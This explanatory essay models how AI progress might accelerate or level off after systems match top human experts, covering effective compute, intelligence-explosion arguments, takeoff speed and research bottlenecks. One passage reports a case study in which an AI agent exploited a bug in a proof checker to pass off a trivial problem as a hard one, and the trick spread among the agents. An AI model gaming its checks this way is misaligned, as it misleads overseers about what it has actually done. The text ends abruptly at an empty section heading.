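# Returns to scaling and algorithmic progress after AI matches top human experts

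## What diminishing and increasing returns mean past expert level

AI systems have improved mainly because developers have trained them with more computing power and researchers have found algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. Both require money, hardware and research effort. Economists call the gain from each additional unit of these inputs its return. Returns diminish if each unit adds less than the one before, and increase if each adds more.

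Once AI systems match the best human experts, more computing power and better algorithms might bring smaller and smaller improvements, and AI might level off slightly above them. Or the systems might take over AI research, so that each gain brings the next one sooner. Diminishing returns are compatible with either outcome, because progress can speed up even as each step gets harder, as long as research effort grows fast enough.

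### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year.

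Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory trains its next model with 10 times the compute and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, it has 30 times the effective compute. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old algorithms and 30 times the physical compute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. Computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by a factor of 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down because each factor is uncertain.

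Multiplying like this assumes that a better algorithm helps as much on a small computer as on a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that past algorithmic progress helped disproportionately at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case in which capability equals training compute times either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 3 to 10 lifts capability from 30 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory buys more compute. They also offer a less worrying explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' finding, which is that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers.

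### From compute to faster research

People who talk about "returns to scaling" may mean any of four relations, and arguments often slide from one to another.

The best-measured return to scaling is the drop in prediction error as compute increases. A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its pretraining loss is its average error on text it has not seen. This loss falls smoothly as compute rises, following curves called scaling laws. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the last.

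It is much harder to predict how a lower error rate turns into ability, such as finishing a proof or repairing a program. Sometimes a skill seems to appear all at once. Genewein and colleagues note that some of these jumps may come from how people score the tests. If a test gives credit only for a wholly correct answer, scores can jump while the underlying error rate falls gradually.

The practical value of AI's ability then depends on how firms use it and how long physical work takes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, even though models improved greatly in that time.

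Acceleration depends most on how much greater ability speeds up further AI research. This effect need not track practical value. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output, and show that algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while the economy does not. They also point out that the size of this effect can change, as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

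A hypothetical example shows how returns can diminish at one end of this chain and increase at the other. Suppose a model's chance of error at each step of a task halves with every tenfold increase in effective compute. Suppose also that research consists of 100-step tasks, that a single error ruins a task, and that AI instantly completes the share of tasks it can finish while people do the rest at their old pace.

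| Effective compute | Chance of error per step | Chance of finishing a 100-step task | Speed of research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2% | 13% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 61% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 78% | 4.5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes half as much error as the one before. Research speed rises by more each time, even in the last row, where the gain in finished tasks has begun to shrink. Someone who tracked only the error rate would conclude that scaling had almost stopped helping just when research was accelerating most. But the example favors acceleration. If half of all research time went to experiments that AI could not shorten, research could never go more than twice as fast, however good the model became.

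### Top-human level

Top-human level means performing as well as the best human specialists in a given field, so a system can reach it in one field but not in another. It is a higher standard than "human-level" AI, which Genewein and colleagues use to mean a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks.

In late 2026, AI is better than the best people at parts of mathematics. An OpenAI system proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Another AI run proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. But Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, tasks with very long contexts and robust planning as clear weaknesses of AI. Its performance on AI research is also uneven. In company test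 results from earlier in 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues review, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few of the complex debugging problems.

There are decent reasons to expect something to change at top-human level. Language models learn largely from human writing, which records human ideas, so they may recombine human concepts very well and still be unable to form new ones. Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind team, calls this possible limit an "abstraction barrier". Genewein and colleagues think that a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but only on pre-Newtonian science, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. This is an intuition rather than a result, and humanity also needed centuries of experiments to get from that science to general relativity.

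Feedback is a more immediate problem. Developers improve models partly by rewarding good outputs, and people struggle to grade work that they could not have done themselves. Automatic graders get round this where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, but they have holes. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. (Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.)

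A system that matches the best AI researchers could also speed up AI progress, because a company could then run thousands of copies of it instead of competing for the few people at that level.

On the other hand, it would be something of a coincidence if the rate of improvement in machine ability changed sharply at the human level. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, scoring each system by its average performance over all computable tasks, with people at one point on it. Computers can also run faster than people, hold more in memory and copy themselves exactly, and these advantages grow with better hardware. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers whether humans might be at the limit of possible intelligence, or on a local peak with no easy path upward, and finds neither very plausible.

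Both views could be right about different fields. The curve might continue smoothly past top-human level in fields where machines can generate their own problems and check their own answers, but bend at that level in fields where only people can do one or the other.

### Good's argument and the missing step

The classic argument that AI would quickly surpass people comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. The famous version, from 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded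 that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

It follows that the machine could design a better machine, but we can't infer how much better it would be or how much work it would take. The difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

Chalmers calls the hidden premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers, who is broadly sympathetic to Good, also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that sequence would be smarter than its designer, as Good argued, but intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

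Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, frames the question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and compares it to a nuclear pile. A pile's behaviour depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. The first pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky distinguishes an intelligence "fizzle" (*k* below 1, as in Chalmers's shrinking series), a "combustion" (slightly above 1, like the growth of the world economy) and an "explosion" (well above 1). He argues for an explosion on the grounds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could. This is a reason to expect *k* to be higher for AI than for human civilisation, but it doesn't show that *k* is above 1.

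Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the research it does each month. The first doubling takes 12 months. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third under 7. If every doubling needs 3 times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Returns diminish in both cases, but progress slows down only in the second. Economists measure this difference with *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

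Sceptics think the slower case is the normal one. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and harder to catch. An essay from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives a mathematical example in which the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Smarter systems then improve themselves faster, but intelligence after time *T* grows only like *T* log *T*, barely faster than linear growth.

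Cunningham and colleagues restate the dispute as a measurable condition on an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the others held fixed. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. It happens if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes human and AI researchers add to that efficiency more than 1% faster. If the increase in speed is exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it is smaller, percentage growth falls over time, as in the Princeton example.

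The choice of measure also matters. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it does not. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in tasks such as weather prediction and protein folding. Whether that counts as steeply diminishing returns depends on how much each additional unit of performance is worth.

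### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from about top-human level to far beyond it. The usual reference is Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which, as Thorstad reports, called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasted months or years. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. This growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Exponential growth with a doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce the same thousandfold increase.

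"Far beyond" is hard to define. Chalmers means a system as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Genewein and colleagues mean one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. AI could reach one of these thresholds years before the other.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff from a different starting point. Its interval runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's median guess was 3 years for that interval and under a year for the further step to superintelligence. Forecasts of "takeoff" can cover different intervals, so comparing them requires checking which one each forecaster had in mind.

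In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI automated all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028. On a slow-takeoff view, AI has to automate the physical production of chips and the rest of its own supply chain before the feedback loop starts, and the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. On a fast-takeoff view, software improvements alone take AI far past human ability within months, and people outside the AI companies see little change in physical technology until after that.

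## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Most models of AI-driven acceleration adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones used it to model the productivity of a whole economy, and others have since applied it to computer chips, crops, medicines and software. The equation separates two reasons why research might yield less than hoped: improvements get harder to find, and researchers duplicate each other's work.

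### The Jones law

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the law as

growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

For AI research, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and its growth rate is the percentage it rises by each month or year. *I* is research input, such as the number of researchers. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If efficiency doubles and research input stays the same, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. That is a fall of 24% if β is 0.4 and 43% if β is 0.8. If β were zero, a team of constant size would deliver the same percentage improvement every year forever.

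λ (lambda) describes the parallelisation penalty, the loss of output per researcher when many work at the same time instead of one after another. Twice as many researchers raise the growth rate by a factor of 2^λ. If λ is 1, progress doubles. If λ is 0.6, it rises by only 52%, because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.

With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, growth slows down indefinitely. To keep it steady, research input has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The difficulty term falls at β times the growth rate of *A*, and the input term rises at λ times the growth rate of *I*. The two cancel when

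growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of *I* = λ ÷ β

This ratio is *r*, the returns to research. If research effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 8, *r* is 1.5. When both grow at constant rates, cumulative research grows as fast as current research, so this definition matches the earlier one, which used cumulative research. Published estimates of *r* for software fall on both sides of 1.

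### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems as good as human researchers take over all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* is proportional to *A*. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same move decades ago for AI that speeds up chip development. Putting *A* in place of *I* gives

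growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth gets faster as efficiency rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows. So progress accelerates only if *r* = λ/β is above 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point but otherwise takes different values.)

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 4 months, nearly twice as fast as the recent pace of roughly a threefold gain per year. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which then does 2^0.6 = 1.52 times as much useful research per month, after the parallelisation penalty.

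If β is 0.4, *r* is 1.5. Each doubling needs 2^0.4 = 1.32 times as much useful research as the one before, but the workforce does 1.52 times as much per month, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If β is 0.8, *r* is 0.75. Each doubling then needs 1.74 times as much research and takes about 15% longer than the last.

| Doublings completed | Gain in efficiency | Months if *r* = 0.75 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 1.5 |
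| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 times | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 times | 27 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 81 | 40 | 23 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 404 | 80 | 29 |

Improvements get harder to find in every column. With *r* at 1.5, the doubling times of 4, 3.5, 3.0 months and so on add up to about 31 months, so infinitely many doublings would occur within that time if nothing intervened.

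The gap between the columns is modest at first but becomes enormous. Over the first five doublings, whether the first doubling takes 4 months or 12 matters more than whether *r* is 0.75 or 1.5. Progress continues even when *r* is below 1. At 0.75, efficiency eventually grows roughly with the fifth power of time, which is slower than any exponential but still gives a thousandfold gain in under seven years. A takeoff could therefore be quite fast on human timescales without being self-sustaining in the economists' sense.

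The derivation assumes that the AI workforce grows in step with *A*. Measures of algorithmic progress usually track the compute needed to *train* a model, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that only the compute needed to *run* a model determines how much AI labour a laboratory has. If training came to need less compute but running did not, the workforce would not keep pace with *A*, and the exponent λ − β would overstate the feedback.

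*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a test of recursive self-improvement that looks stricter. Each system must help build a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. If a comparable improvement means a doubling of efficiency and work means computation, the test agrees with *r* above 1 as long as the stock of chips stays fixed, because a shorter doubling then uses less computation. But a laboratory that keeps adding chips can shorten its doublings even at an *r* of 0.75, while each doubling uses more computation than the last. Sunehag would count that as faster progress but not as recursive self-improvement.

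### Where the model breaks down

The model reaches infinity at 31 months, so it must have stopped describing anything real by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and compares it to the singularities in physical theories, which physicists often read as signs that some effect missing from the equations takes over. A hyperbolic curve could still describe part of the growth well. If efficiency levelled off only after rising a millionfold, the curve with *r* at 1.5 might fit 20 doublings before it failed.

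The Jones law treats feedback as instantaneous, so every tiny gain in efficiency immediately speeds up research. In practice, a person or an AI has to find an improvement, build it into a model, train the model and put it to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that efficiency can reach infinity in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. If cycles have a minimum length, this can't happen, however much each one improves efficiency.

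Suppose each cycle doubles efficiency and no cycle can take less than a month. With *r* at 1.5, the doubling time falls to one month after about 23 months, and growth is exponential from then on. By month 31 efficiency has risen about 200,000-fold, whereas without the one-month limit it would have become infinite. For most practical purposes that is still a very fast takeoff, so the limit weakens the prediction of infinite efficiency more than the prediction of acceleration.

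Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, because the loops that matter most are slow. Designing a successor to the lithography machines that print advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better way to pretrain a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software scaffold around a model in seconds, but those improvements alone would probably run out quickly. Ord finds it plausible that growth starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the cycles, settles into a faster exponential, and finally levels off.

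Growth can also keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity. If a system improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but still have a finite value on every date. This can't happen under the Jones law with AI labour, where all faster-than-exponential growth is hyperbolic. Ord shows that this restriction comes from using a power function in the equation. A few months of rising growth rates would therefore be evidence of acceleration, but would do little to show whether the hyperbolic model was right.

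### Feedback loops as a graph

The derivation above assumes that AI does all research. Cunningham and colleagues, whose definition of self-sustaining acceleration appears in the previous section, have a model that also covers the period when people and AI work together. They draw it as a graph in which each node is a quantity, such as algorithmic efficiency or the rate of algorithmic improvement. Each arrow means that one quantity helps to produce another, and the strength of the arrow is an elasticity.

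The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 1%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.6%, the loop has a strength of 0.6. Because the elasticities are multiplied, one low elasticity weakens the whole loop, however high the others are.

The basic graph has two loops. In one, past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder. In the other, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Growth sustains its own acceleration if the strengths of the two loops sum to more than 1, and dies out if they sum to less. It is exponential only if the sum is exactly 1.

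The Jones law is a special case in which the direct loop has a strength of 1 − β and, when AI does all the research, the core loop has a strength of λ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the two strengths add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If β is 0.8 instead, they add up to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The sum is above 1 exactly when *r* is above 1.

The graph is more useful when AI does only part of the work. Suppose that *r* is 1.5 but a 1% rise in capability adds only 0.5% to total research effort, because people and experiments supply the rest. The core loop then has a strength of 0.3, the loop strengths sum to 0.9, and progress doesn't sustain its own acceleration. It would if a 1% rise in capability added more than about 0.67% to research effort. An estimate of *r* above 1 is therefore not enough to show that progress would sustain its acceleration, unless AI has also taken over nearly everything that limits research.

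The elasticities could also change over time. They could rise as AI learns to do more of the research, or fall if experiments, data or human judgment became scarce. A laboratory could cross the threshold, accelerate for a while and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the likely case, and that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable.

They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. As two of them explain in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research without people. It is already happening under the loosest definition but may never happen under the strictest. In the same note, they describe the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress as the least certain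 part of the graph, although every version of the core loop depends on it.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

In an extended version of the graph, Cunningham and colleagues split capability into the narrow and broad kinds described earlier. Only narrow capability feeds back into algorithms in this version, so whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates doesn't depend on broad capability.

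Broad capability also accelerates only if better algorithms keep passing through to it. If the pass-through weakens by 0.3% for every 1% rise in efficiency in the system whose loops sum to 1.2, the sum for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Growth in broad capability then slows down, even though algorithms improve faster and faster.

The split is a simplification, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Progress would probably accelerate in abilities whose results are easy to check, including algorithm tuning and much of mathematics and programming. The economic effects would be real but very uneven. Progress could also spill over into fields where data are scarce, for example if an AI working to raise benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples. The case for a purely narrow acceleration depends on such discoveries being rare, and nobody has measured how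 rare they are.

AI may also be unevenly good at AI research itself. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take 50 units of compute, and AI can improve the algorithm for only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts that step to 5 units and the total from 100 to 55. Even an infinite improvement would only cut the total to 50. A 1% gain in the improvable step raises overall efficiency by about 0.5% at the start, but by only about 0.09% after the tenfold improvement.

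Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt: progress accelerates while AI works through the part it is good at, then stalls on the rest. Progress would resume if AI learned to improve the rest too. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is near its limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts in work that is cheap to verify, such as making models run faster, and smaller ones in the design of new architectures, where a proper test is expensive.

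A year of accelerating algorithmic progress could therefore be either the start of a long acceleration or a temporary spurt. The curve for overall efficiency might look the same in both cases until the easy component ran out of room to improve. Records of which parts of the training process were improving would help to tell the two apart.

### The loop through revenue and investment

Compute has been fixed in the models so far, but better AI earns money that buys more chips. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, develops a general theory of growth in which several technologies improve one another and the wider economy feeds back into all of them. Cunningham and colleagues use this theory to add economic feedback loops to their graph.

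The added loops start when a more capable model raises output, meaning either a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. Some of the extra income pays for training compute and data, which raise capability directly. Some pays for compute to run experiments and AI researchers, which speeds up algorithmic progress. In principle, AI could accelerate through the first route alone, without contributing to AI research, because the income it generates would fund more training.

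With several stocks growing at once, the condition for acceleration concerns the whole matrix of effects that they have on one another (its largest eigenvalue has to exceed 1). For the case at hand it reduces to a sum of three terms. Take the slowing example, with *r* at 0.75, and suppose:

- a 1% rise in capability raises the company's revenue by 0.2%, and its purchases of compute rise in step with revenue;
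- 1% more training compute raises capability by 1%;
- 1% more compute for experiments and AI researchers speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.3%.

The core software feedback loop contributes *r*, which is 0.75. Training compute contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and research compute contributes 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.075, where 0.8 is β. The total is 1.025, just over the threshold of 1, although the software feedback loop alone falls well short of it. Evidence that *r* is below 1 is therefore enough to rule out crossing the threshold only if the stock of chips is fixed.

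These loops are slower, though. Better code can spread through a laboratory in days, while a new data centre needs land, power and newly manufactured chips. An acceleration that depended on investment would look more like the slow takeoff described in the previous section, in which AI has to speed up its own supply chain first. Spending also depends less closely on capability than the model implies. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for research mostly with investors' money, not revenue. Investors may spend much more than AI currently earns, or pull back while capability is still rising.

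### Cognitive reinvestment and reproduction numbers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, connects the returns on cognitive reinvestment that Yudkowsky wrote about to the Jones law, with *r* as a measure of those returns. The informal arguments on each side can then be restated as claims about λ and β.

To make the case for a fizzle, Yudkowsky observes that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in performance. If an AI that invests work *w* in itself gets back only log *w*, reinvestment soon adds almost nothing. With *w* at 1,000, the first round returns 6.908 (using natural logarithms), the second returns 6.915, and further rounds barely change the return. In the same scenario, a million copies of John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one, which amounts to a λ close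 to zero.

The case for an intelligence explosion draws on human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains apparently didn't get steeply harder. Yudkowsky admits that this is greatly oversimplified. It is also only indirect evidence about engineering, since natural selection and researchers find improvements in very different ways. But it counts against the idea that every gain in intelligence must take exponentially more effort than the last.

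The Jones law leaves out Yudkowsky's point that an AI, unlike people, could improve its own brain. Economists estimate λ and β from human researchers, and the derivation above only adds more researchers of the same quality. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as a kind of lower bound, since AI could also use its research time to become more intelligent. How much that would add is unknown, and it can't be inferred from estimates of *r* based on human research, because human researchers have never made themselves more intelligent in this way.

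Yudkowsky's nuclear pile also illustrates how delay slows growth. The multiplication factor determines whether a reaction grows, but how fast it grows depends on the time between generations. The reaction in the pile grew slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If the other neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication factor, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

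*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) combines both in a single model. Its central quantity, which resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, is the extra research productivity that a small gain in capability produces, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, where the Jones law with AI labour gives a return of λ and a hardening of β. In the simplest case, the reproduction number is therefore λ/β, which equals *r*, and Burtsev notes that it is closely related to the condition of Cunningham and colleagues.

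Burtsev's model differs by accounting for losses and delay. Only some of the gain from an improvement survives testing, review and deployment. If 60% does, a reproduction number of 1.5 becomes 0.9, and the system falls below the threshold of 1 with no change in the AI itself. Delay also limits how fast gains can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach a new model, a small gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however much research the laboratory does in between.

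Progress also spreads between companies. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.8, too low to sustain acceleration, and each also gains from the other's progress with a strength of 0.3. Ignoring delays, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. Measurements within a single company could therefore miss an industry-wide acceleration.

In this framework, extra money or staff can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, because they multiply the feedback and the rising difficulty by the same factor. A system just past the threshold amplifies so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress. Burtsev concludes that fast benchmark improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI research has become self-amplifying.

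### Research ability is more than one quantity

In their simplest forms, all these models represent an AI's ability or efficiency as a single number. Yudkowsky places fizzle, combustion and explosion along one line, but he cautions that it compresses several dimensions that could vary independently.

Ord separates two difficulties in measuring intelligence. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and so about how to weigh one ability against another. Even if they agreed on a ranking of all AI systems, they would still need to decide how far apart the systems are. For example, chess players use Elo ratings, which are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially, and both descriptions are correct.

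A quantity that goes to infinity on a certain date also does so on a logarithmic scale, so the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale doesn't change whether the model predicts a singularity. It can change whether growth counts as faster than exponential. On a scale with a maximum, the infinity may disappear. For example, if a system's accuracy on some set of tasks reaches 100% in June, its average time between failures becomes infinite in June, but nothing strange has happened. The system might still be poor at learning on the job or at having original ideas.

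Tadepalli's more specific objection is that the Jones law adds up researchers as if they were interchangeable. Taken literally, the law implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a mediocre AI would replace an excellent one. On this assumption, an AI that matches the best human researchers gives a laboratory nothing it couldn't get by running more copies of a weaker model.

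Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks that all need doing. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform, and capability is the share of tasks it can perform. People do the rest, which limits how fast research can go. Suppose people are needed for 10% of tasks and no task can substitute for another. Even with unlimited AI labour, research goes at most 10 times as fast as before, because the most human researchers can do is move all their effort to that 10%. If the human share falls to 5%, the limit rises to 20 times. The limit rises more steeply as the human share falls if extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others.

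In this model, acceleration can sustain itself only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the limit set by human tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit research, while improving only capability spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. In Tadepalli's rough calibration, efficiency is more likely to be the constraint.

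The model also allows progress to accelerate indefinitely even though people always keep some share of the tasks, provided that their share shrinks fast enough. The simple derivation of *r* assumes that AI already does every task, whereas here acceleration depends on how fast AI takes over tasks, which researchers can begin to measure before AI does all of them.

Tadepalli's split only partly solves the original problem. Within each task, doing the work brilliantly still counts the same as doing it adequately at lower cost. That seems reasonable for writing test code, but much less so for choosing which experiment to run.

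## Bottlenecks and ceilings that could stop acceleration

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does all the research, as long as nothing else runs short. But a laboratory also needs chips for experiments, as well as data and time for training. Algorithms also can't become more efficient forever.

These limits have very different implications for takeoff speed. Some could prevent progress from accelerating at all, while others would end an acceleration already under way, perhaps after AI had far surpassed top human experts.

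### Compute for experiments

Genewein and colleagues suspect that the rising difficulty of research will slow progress only slightly. They argue that a company could run about twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by giving them priority over other work on its chips. But if the stock of chips is fixed, the company may have to take those chips from experiments. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so this compute bottleneck could leave a vast number of them waiting for results.

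Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it can take the form

research input = [*a* × *E*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*E* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, both measured relative to their starting amounts. The weight *a* is how much compute matters at the start, so if *a* is 0.5, 1% more compute raises research input by 0.5%. ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. If it is 0, the formula becomes *E*^*a* × *L*^(1−*a*), and more labour always helps, though by less and less. If it is below 0, research hits a cap when only one input grows.

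Suppose the weights are equal, ρ is −0.2 and compute stays at 1. As *L* grows, *L*^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches 0.5^(1/ρ) = 0.5^(−5) = 32. Unlimited AI labour therefore speeds up research by at most 32 times. This cap rises steeply as ρ approaches zero and falls as compute's weight increases.

| ρ | Cap, equal weights | Cap, two-thirds of the weight on compute | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour, equal weights |
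| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 7.6 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 58 | 18 |
| 0 | none | none | 32 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 266 |

A ρ of −0.1 and a ρ of −0.2 would be very hard to tell apart in real data, yet the cap at −0.1 is 32 times the cap at −0.2. The gap is much smaller over the first thousandfold increase in labour, which yields an 18-fold gain at −0.1 and a 10-fold gain at −0.2. According to Tadepalli, models of AI-driven growth usually assume values equivalent to a ρ between −1 and −0.5, which would mean caps of only 2 to 4 with equal weights. Those values are based on economy-wide data about capital and labour, so they are a weak guide to AI laboratories.

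Progress can stop accelerating long before research reaches the cap. With equal weights, progress accelerates at the start only if *r* is above 2. If *r* is 3, progress accelerates at first, but labour matters less as it becomes abundant, and with ρ at −0.2 the acceleration ends once labour has grown 32-fold.

Research could still gain a lot from a single jump to the cap. Suppose AI labour becomes so abundant that research input rises 32-fold. With a λ of 0.6 for the parallelisation penalty, algorithmic progress becomes 8 times as fast. Because more labour no longer helps, the pace then falls by 24% with each doubling of efficiency if β is 0.4, and it returns to its old level after 7.5 doublings. If a doubling used to take four months, efficiency would rise about 180-fold in 11 months. This acceleration isn't self-sustaining, but people outside the laboratory might not care much about the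 distinction.

### Evidence from AI companies' spending

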